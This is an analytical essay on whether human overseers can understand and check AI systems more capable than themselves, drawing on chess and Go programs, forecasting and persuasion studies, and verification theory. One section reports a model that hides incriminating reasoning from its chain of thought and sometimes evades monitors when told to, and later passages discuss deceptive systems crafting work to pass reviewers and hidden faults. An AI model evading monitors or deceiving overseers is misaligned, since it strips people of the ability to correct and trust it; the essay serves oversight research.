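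### Universal explanation and cognitive closure

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand any part of the world that can be explained. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He considers the suggestion that some truths might be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. If people lack only speed and memory, he replies, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Brains and computers are already universal, so with enough time and storage either can carry out any computation that the other can. Deutsch takes the claim that people lack something no tool could supply as a claim that the world cannot be explained, and he compares it to an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks an AI would also be a universal explainer, so it would not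 differ from people in kind.

The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the possibility, which Deutsch rejects, that some things are beyond human understanding. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, and that people are closed to this property because of how they form concepts and theories. Something natural can be beyond a mind's grasp, as electrons are for dogs, so Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural seems unfair to McGinn.

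Closure is very hard to establish, though. People have failed for centuries to explain consciousness, but that could be because they are closed to the answer or because the problem is merely difficult. Closure also depends on the type of mind, which is different from its level of ability. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor writes that, in McGinn's view, people are either not smart enough to solve the problem or "smart in the wrong way". If they are smart in the wrong way, the size of a capability gap is a poor guide to what they could understand. They might understand a far superior system that uses familiar concepts but be baffled by a modest one that uses unfamiliar concepts.

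Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing something to understanding it. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word fragment. A person doing one of these every second, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years to arrive at the same fragment, and she still wouldn't know why the model produced it.

Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raise similar objections. One points out that a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic and so could perform any computational operation, but he wouldn't know why he was performing them and couldn't work them out again if he forgot them. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The same commenter replies that the pencil helped because the important results ended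 up back in Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. That only works when the important results are few enough for a person to hold in his head.

Deutsch could fairly answer that explanations are much shorter than the computations they explain. Engineers understand the gas in a cylinder through its temperature and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. An overseer might likewise understand a model's decision from an accurate two-page explanation. This is a better defence than hand simulation, but it works only if the decision can be explained accurately at that length.

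### Chess endgame databases

In some chess endgames, nobody has found a short explanation of perfect play. An endgame database gives the outcome of every position with a particular small set of pieces. To build one, a program starts from all the checkmate positions and works backwards. It marks a position as won if the player to move has a move that leaves her opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every legal move leaves her opponent in a won position. The program repeats this until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

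A player who follows a chess endgame database never makes a mistake, but she may not understand her moves. In some endings with seven pieces, the shortest forced win takes more than 500 moves. Michie (1985) wrote that an early database by the computer scientist Ken Thompson was complete but contained none of the goals, risks and themes that chess masters think in. A player could not learn from it that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie wanted engineers to build a "conceptual interface" between such machines and people.

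People can sometimes learn from a database without an explanation of its moves. In 1977 the chess grandmaster Walter Browne played an endgame with a queen against a rook defended by Ken Thompson's database. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed. After about two weeks of study he tried again from a similar position and won on the 50th move, still far more moves than the database would have needed.

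The pseudonymous essayist Gwern used these databases to challenge Manheim's suggestion that people can follow superhuman chess. Gwern argued that when a database plays out a 50-move checkmate, any human sense of understanding it is largely an illusion, because the moves are brute facts about the whole tree of possible games. There may be no explanation of them that even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could understand, just as there may be none for the value of pi's billionth digit.

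Manheim replied that the database's answers come from exhaustive search, which takes no special intelligence. If the moves have no explanation, a superintelligence doesn't understand them either, and an overseer with the same database can play that endgame just as well. Exhaustive search is impossible for most practical problems. A plan with ten options at each of 50 steps has 10^50 versions, too many for any computer to check. A superintelligence would need general ideas about which options to try, and people might or might not be able to learn those ideas.

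Manheim's example of such an idea is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished Lee and the commentators. Manheim wasn't sure whether the move was impossible to understand in the terms Go experts use or was just a new style they could learn.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in its neural network, as they report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

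Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They worked with the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each position. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each activation, and searched for a *v* with as little total weight as possible that satisfied

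*v* · *z*_t⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*_t⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *z*_t⁺ stands for the activations *t* moves into the line of play AlphaZero preferred, and *z*_t⁻ for those *t* moves into an inferior line. The formula picks out something consistently more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternative. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things the plan avoids.

The researchers then used two filters and kept fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts. The first accepted a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know it but could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

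Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some category, took part in the human test. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. One player improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

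In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's defences so much that White could later sacrifice its queen. The grandmaster had missed this idea but understood it after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, calling it clever and explaining why it worked.

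The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved giving up material for more space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards. The preprint suggests that people prioritise the king's safety more than AlphaZero does. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

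Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They compared each player only with that player's own earlier score, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. I think a more important limit for oversight is that the filters selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, and the players were among the best alive. The experiment shows that some people can learn some superhuman ideas. It provides little evidence about overseers with ordinary ability, or about the 98% of candidate concepts that the filters removed, though some, perhaps many, of those were ideas that people already had or that applied to a single position.

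### How human Go changed after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game. New moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the quality index before 2016, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

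Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position no professional has seen. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who lacked access to the new software during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

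According to the same review, however, the quality of decisions levelled off after a gain of two percentage points in less than two years. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves across more than 118,000 games. Professionals learned from the programs but did not catch up with them. Games are also unusually easy to learn from, because the rules are fixed and everyone can see who won. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls them a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

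### Written reasoning as a window on a model

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read these steps without special tools. But the steps may leave out what actually led to the answer, so an overseer can follow all of them and still not understand why the model gave it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

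OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The model card, which The Stack quotes, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

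OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that overall Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

Some design choices could make a model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which run a model's internal layers repeatedly so the model can compute more without writing more words. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged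 the company to lead work on an industry standard.

Companies could agree to avoid such designs, whatever the size of the capability gap. But Astra's greater control over its written reasoning is an ability that may keep growing as models improve. A wider gap could then make systems harder to understand, even if people could have followed all the reasoning they left out.

### When overseers need the reasons

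People can rely on an endgame database without understanding the moves in it, because they can understand how a program built it and can check any entry with a second program. For some other work, a reliable test of the result would serve just as well.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority suggests that a good track record might also be enough. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can judge whether it does without understanding its reasoning. But they have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison becomes harder when the system's own decisions have changed the conditions they would use to make it.

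Knowing a system's reasons matters most when an overseer has to predict how it will behave in untested cases. Suppose a program detects bleeding in head scans partly by recognising which scanner took the image, because one hospital sends its sickest patients to that scanner. The program could pass every test at that hospital and fail at the next one. A radiologist who knew it relied on the scanner would see the danger before anyone deployed it elsewhere, but she could not detect the problem from its test score alone.

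An overseer might have to decide before any result exists. A government that asks an AI system for a thirty-year plan to rebuild its power grid can't wait thirty years to see whether the plan was good. Its engineers need either reasons they can follow or parts of the plan they can test now.

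## Whether greater intelligence brings diminishing returns

Nobody can predict fuel prices or electricity demand accurately thirty years ahead, so even a far more capable AI system might plan a power grid only slightly better than good engineers do. Several writers defend human judgment by appealing to limits like this one. Their argument runs:

1. In many domains, each further gain in intelligence improves results by less than the one before.
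2. Even a far more capable AI system would therefore outperform people only modestly in those domains.
3. Human judgment would therefore stay competitive there.

If greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, even much more intelligent systems would widen the gap in results between them and their overseers only slightly. A small gap would not be enough to show that people can oversee these systems, because an overseer who does nearly as well as a system may still be unable to tell when the system is wrong.

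### Easy tasks and impossible ones

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a task may leave little room to improve on human performance. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that not even a superintelligence could do it well. They concentrate on hard tasks and look for proof in chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially.

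Weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere predict the next few days fairly well, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the location's historical climate. Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*, the error doubles every *d* days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. The forecast is then useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

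Measuring the atmosphere a million times more precisely divides *e* by a million. Since a million is about 2^20, the error needs 20 more doublings to reach *E*. If it doubles every two days, the improvement adds about 40 days to the forecast. Adding another 40 days would require instruments a trillion times more precise than the original ones. These gains could not continue forever, because quantum physics limits the precision of any measurement.

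Forty more days of foresight would still be a great advantage. A grain trader who could see the weather seven weeks ahead while her competitors could see only ten days would soon be very rich. The formula shows that foresight becomes harder to extend, but it doesn't show that a little more of it has little value.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistical patterns. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Madrid on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be higher than in January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict these patterns better than people do, and might find ones that people have missed. They suspect that some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a particular person over a long period.

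### When something other than intelligence is scarce

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a concept from economics to explain why intelligence may bring diminishing returns. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, data, the complexity of the problem itself, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics.

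Suppose a new drug takes eight years to develop, four of them spent on thinking and four on waiting for trial results. A system that thought a hundred times faster would cut the first four years to about 15 days, but the drug would still take just over four years. A system that thought a million times faster would save only another two weeks.

Yet Amodei rejects the conclusion that intelligence beyond the human level would add little. He thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, perhaps one major discovery a year, and that cleverer researchers could make them at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing, a delay that slow experiments don't explain. He also expects intelligence to eventually find ways around many of the limits,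 for example by replacing some animal experiments with faster laboratory methods.

A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it, since AI systems might devote many times more intellectual labour to it than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. This is a fair challenge to the items on Amodei's list that depend on current technology or law, but much less so to the speed of light.

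In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that an AI system's advantage shrinks as it plans further ahead. They say a sophisticated model can beat a simple one by a wide margin over short periods, but over long enough periods both do about as well as a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to make a bigger difference as an engineer than as a chief executive.

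Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average. The data suggest that other qualities matter more for leadership among people. But the scores only compare humans with each other, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a much larger difference in ability.

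Barak and Edelman also compare an AI system that has its own long-term strategy with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. A company's directors could keep a human chief executive and give her AI engineers and advisers that do short, checkable pieces of work. The AI system with its own strategy would then have to outperform people who already had most of the benefits of AI.

The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, describing intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. A nearly perfect ball can't get much rounder. But he concedes that machines would have other advantages, such as speed.

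### Small margins and many copies

A system that is only slightly better than people may still win far more. A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets has almost no advantage on a single bet, but over 1,000 independent bets she has an 89% chance of finishing ahead. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner points out that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few percent better than most people's can make billions on the stock market.

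Advantages also multiply across tasks. If one manufacturer gets 10% more from its materials than a competitor at each of ten successive stages, it ends up with 2.6 times as much product. Software can also be copied and run faster. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. An organisation running them could be far ahead of any human organisation even if no copy were wiser than a good human expert.

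Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) gives an example of returns that diminished only after a large gain, though it rests on a founder's word. He said his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The article suggests that the AI didn't need to forecast better than the best people, since it could search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. The founder said it couldn't repeat the feat, because it had already taken the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

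A low ceiling in one domain is also no evidence of a low ceiling in another. The physics that makes next month's weather unpredictable doesn't limit how well a system can write software or design a protein. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that their conclusion fails if even one kind of elaborate strategy gives an AI system a large advantage.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

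Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, made the argument testable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave so much room for improvement. On many tasks, they say, people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that comes from chance and that no skill can remove. In two passages quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

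They expect people to keep an important role in overseeing AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicted that most human tasks would eventually consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them.

Forecasting tournaments provide the most direct test of the first prediction. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) compares forecasting bots with professional forecasters the site selects for their track record. Metaculus' tournament from January to April 2026 had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. When the review *AI forecasting in 2026* appeared, the professional team had beaten the bot team in every comparison.

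A bot's rank depends heavily on whom it competes against. In the public Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130. But most entrants answered only some of the questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, it ranked in the bottom half. A more specialised bot came third overall, behind two people.

In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best bots would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top professionals about 36. At the recent rate of improvement, 0.9 points a month, the bots would catch up in about six months. The estimate relies on an older measurement of how much specialised software helps a model, and several people in the field thought it underestimated the bots.

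On another test, ForecastBench, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) ranked first. But Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that several AI systems were too close behind for the difference to be statistically significant. Lightning Rod admits that the superforecasters answered a different set of questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that many questions concern data series, such as interest rates and temperatures, whose long histories suit AI. Both companies have an interest in the result, since Lightning Rod has its own model in the ranking and Good Judgment sells human forecasts.

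Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction therefore still held in the spring of 2026, though only narrowly. The essay *AI is not normal technology* calls both predictions falsified or soon to be falsified. That seems premature for forecasting, because their view is compatible with bots reaching the human level. A bot that went on to beat teams of top forecasters by a wide margin would count heavily against it.

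### AI systems against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Their discussion partner was either an AI system or a human persuader, assigned at random, and they were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic instead.

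The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

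| Persuader | Increase in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

No human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems' average. Coaching raised the debaters' average by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

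The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Under the limit, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This fits Chollet's picture quite well, because the AI had no measurable advantage over the best human persuaders once it could no longer write faster and at greater length.

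In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

These results do not quite refute the second prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's self-interest, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild case of it. The human persuaders also had no AI help during the conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Still, the experiments count against the broader claim that skilled people are already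 close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short text exchanges between strangers.

### Whether a person improves the system's work

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, compare AI systems with people who use AI. But if the human in a human–AI team no longer contributes anything, the team may stay competitive only because of the AI.

This has already happened in chess. According to Verdict, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which pairs of one person and one program compete, after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. Barak and Edelman write that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero was released and chess programs became much stronger, presumably because the gap had grown so wide that a human partner would no longer help.

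Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than that when the person was the better of the two, and worse when the AI was.

An overseer who corrects some of a system's errors can still lower its overall accuracy. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and an overseer may replace any answer. If she corrects half of the five errors, she adds 2.5 correct answers. If she also wrongly replaces 3% of the 95 correct answers, she loses 2.85. Together they get 94.65 right, slightly fewer than the system alone.

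In general, if the system is right with probability *p*, she helps only if

(share of errors she corrects) / (share of correct answers she spoils) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

This ratio has to exceed 1.5 for a system that is right 60% of the time, 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. If the system keeps improving while the overseer's skill stays the same, she will eventually do harm by intervening as freely as before.

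She can avoid this by intervening less often. The formula counts every error equally, but an overseer might accept a hundred small mistakes and step in only when an answer could kill someone. If preventing one such death is worth many unnecessary delays, she can be valuable even though she lowers the system's average score, provided she can recognise the dangerous cases.

### Why similar results do not mean she can spot errors

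The two causes of small headroom have opposite consequences for oversight. An adult who plays tic-tac-toe as well as a perfect system will also notice any wrong move. On a question about politics ten years from now, the same adult may match the system because both are mostly guessing, so her equal score doesn't help her tell which of its guesses are bad.

Randomness also makes errors hard to find afterwards. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound. Only a long record can show whether a system forecasts well, and comparing two forecasters takes a longer record the closer they are in skill. Telling a forecaster who is right 62% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes nearly 5,000 yes-or-no questions each, if they answer separate sets of questions. The same irreducible error that limits how far a system can outperform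 people would also hide a small, persistent bias in its advice.

Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a probability of 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have made the same mistake, and a single outcome in 2040 will be little evidence of which forecaster judged best.

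Ability close to the system's helps an overseer if she can do the task herself and her errors are independent of its errors. Suppose a radiologist and a program each misread 10% of scans, for unrelated reasons. They will both misread the same scan only about 1% of the time, so most of the program's errors will show up as disagreements, which a third reader can examine. But the radiologist has to repeat the program's work, which she could do for a sample of scans, though hardly for everything that a million copies of the program produce.

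Hackenburg and colleagues report the most direct evidence on whether people notice errors. They used an automated system to check the persuaders' factual claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims also contributed about as much as accurate ones to participants' sense that they had learned a lot. The participants were members of the public with no time to look anything up, so trained auditors would probably do better. But an auditor who spent two minutes on each of the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would need 74 minutes to check a 14-minute exchange.

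Barak and Edelman propose that leaders take an AI adviser's recommendation only if it comes with an explanation of how it would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share. This proposal depends less on people matching AI than their argument about diminishing returns suggests. They also appeal to a theme of theoretical computer science, that checking a solution is easier than finding it. Where that is true, an overseer could be much worse than the system at a task and still recognise a bad answer.

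## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes only a few minutes. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are unchanged. Someone who has never finished a Sudoku can do this as reliably as a champion. The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking whether an answer is good.

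Factoring shows how wide this gap can be. A person looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 needs 24 divisions if she tries the primes in order, ending with 89, but she can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) uses two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check the right pair in a split second, but finding it from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

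Checking a factorization by multiplying takes the same work whoever found the factors. No system, however capable, can make 89 × 96 equal 8,633, so the capability gap has no effect on this check. It is much less clear how many of the tasks people want AI systems to do resemble factoring.

### P and NP

Complexity theorists use two classes, P and NP, to compare solving problems with checking answers. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. Deciding whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of any size can be completed is in NP, because a completed grid is a certificate.

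Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need the certificate. Nobody has proved that NP contains any other problems, but most theorists believe it does. If they are right, some problems have answers that are easy to check, but no algorithm can always find them efficiently as the problems get larger.

A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If a grid has no solution, there may be no short proof of that, and a checker might have to work through an enormous number of attempts. Overseers often need to confirm that something doesn't exist, such as a security flaw in a program.

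### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw the wrong lesson from NP. By definition, NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ implies nothing about how common such problems are.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

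Commenters object that the example compares two different jobs, since the writer can pick an easy program while the checker has to cope with any program she receives. One suggests a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but a person who sees only the result would have to factor it to be sure it has that form. If the maker also hands over the primes, the checker no longer has to factor the number. Another commenter says that verifying, in the sense that matters for NP, means checking the evidence for a claim, and Wentworth's program comes with no evidence.

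### Rejecting what cannot be checked

An overseer can refuse any work that she can't check. One commenter gives the example of a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If she gets one of 6.0000001 inches, she would need very precise instruments, and a definition of "tall", to check it, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if she asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one she gets does, she can ask for another.

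A reply in the same discussion is that this works only if the overseer knows when she has been unable to check something. A system trying to deceive her would try to produce work that seemed fine to her, so she would have no reason to send it back.

Even when an AI system isn't deceptive, an overseer who rejects work she can't verify will lose some good work. More capable systems will probably produce more good work that she can't verify, so the loss is likely to grow as the capability gap widens. A company that rejects such work could fall behind a competitor that acts on advice it doesn't understand, at least while the advice is good.

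Asking again also gives bad work another chance to be accepted. Suppose 1% of a system's proposals are good, and the overseer accepts all of those but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she accepts 10 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so five in six of those she accepts are bad. If half the proposals were good, she would accept 500 good ones and 25 bad ones. Her approval is therefore least reliable when good proposals are rare, as they probably are for the hardest tasks.

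### Faults that someone else points out

An overseer can check faults that an AI finds instead of finding every one herself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in code. But if a language model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it.

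The sand-pile commenter makes the same argument about security. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while a defender has to search everywhere, so it is very hard to tell whether a program is secure. But once someone points out a real flaw, it is usually easy to confirm.

Another commenter objects that the overseer can confirm and fix every reported fault and still not know whether any remain. When the helper stops reporting faults, she can be reassured only if it would have reported any that were left.

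Engineers can estimate how many faults a check has missed by planting some faults of their own. If a helper finds 18 of 20 planted faults and 45 genuine ones, there were probably about 50 genuine faults, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that genuine faults are no harder to find than planted ones, which is reasonable for accidental faults but not for faults that a more capable system has hidden on purpose.

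Some faults might also be too subtle for people to recognise even after someone points them out. One commenter argues that people would mostly miss such faults, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The sand-pile commenter replies that researchers can look for faults that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common each kind is. This commenter had also looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious effect, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once they knew where to look.

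Researchers can also settle some disputes about software by running the code, whereas nobody can run a similar test on a thirty-year economic plan. A person who can't follow the argument that a program is insecure will be convinced when someone breaks into it.

### Properties that buyers fail to notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth thinks that the properties people can easily check rarely include all the ones they care about. For example, a badly positioned chair and screen can make someone hold her neck at an awkward angle for hours, and she may never work out why it hurts later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect what people buy.

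One commenter replies that Wentworth is attacking the wrong claim, because checking can be easier than producing without being easy. Someone can tell whether a chair is comfortable with far less effort than it would take to build one, which is a good reason to buy a chair instead. Wentworth answers that handing over work on a dangerous AI system can be unsafe if there is even one property that people's survival depends on and they can't check.

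Both points seem right, because they concern different decisions. Delegation is worthwhile if checking takes less effort than doing the work, but it is safe only if the checks cover everything that could do serious harm. A bad chair usually doesn't, and the buyer can replace it. Wentworth claims that most of the things in his house are bad in ways he hadn't noticed, but this is only an impression, and another commenter says research on popular products mostly turns up good features.

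Some faults also take time to appear. A commenter lists hydrogenated vegetable oil among products that seemed like good ideas but whose problems emerged only after people had made and sold them, sometimes decades later.

Wentworth also says that choosing the best fridge by one's own long-term values is a problem outside NP. A commenter corrects him, pointing out that complexity theory classifies only problems that can be stated exactly, and nobody can state this one exactly. The difficulty of stating problems exactly also limits machine-checked proofs.

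### Conditions for an easy check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
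5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on this problem by proposing solutions and scoring them.

If Wei is right, AI systems will pull ahead of people fastest on the tasks people can check best. METR's 2026 results fit this prediction, since models kept improving on tasks a computer can score but did worse on tasks that required judgment. This pattern would help oversight, but only if people used the systems just for tasks they can check well. A company might well train a system on mathematics and code and then ask it for advice on strategy, where none of the five conditions clearly holds.

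Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests can check a program faster than a person can read it. Somebody has to know the answers to write a key, so there can't be one for problems that only the AI system can solve. Tests don't require knowing the answers, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of.

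Wei also says that a layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team of engineers years. But a layperson who sees that photographs load still can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely, which is the kind of hidden property that worries Wentworth.

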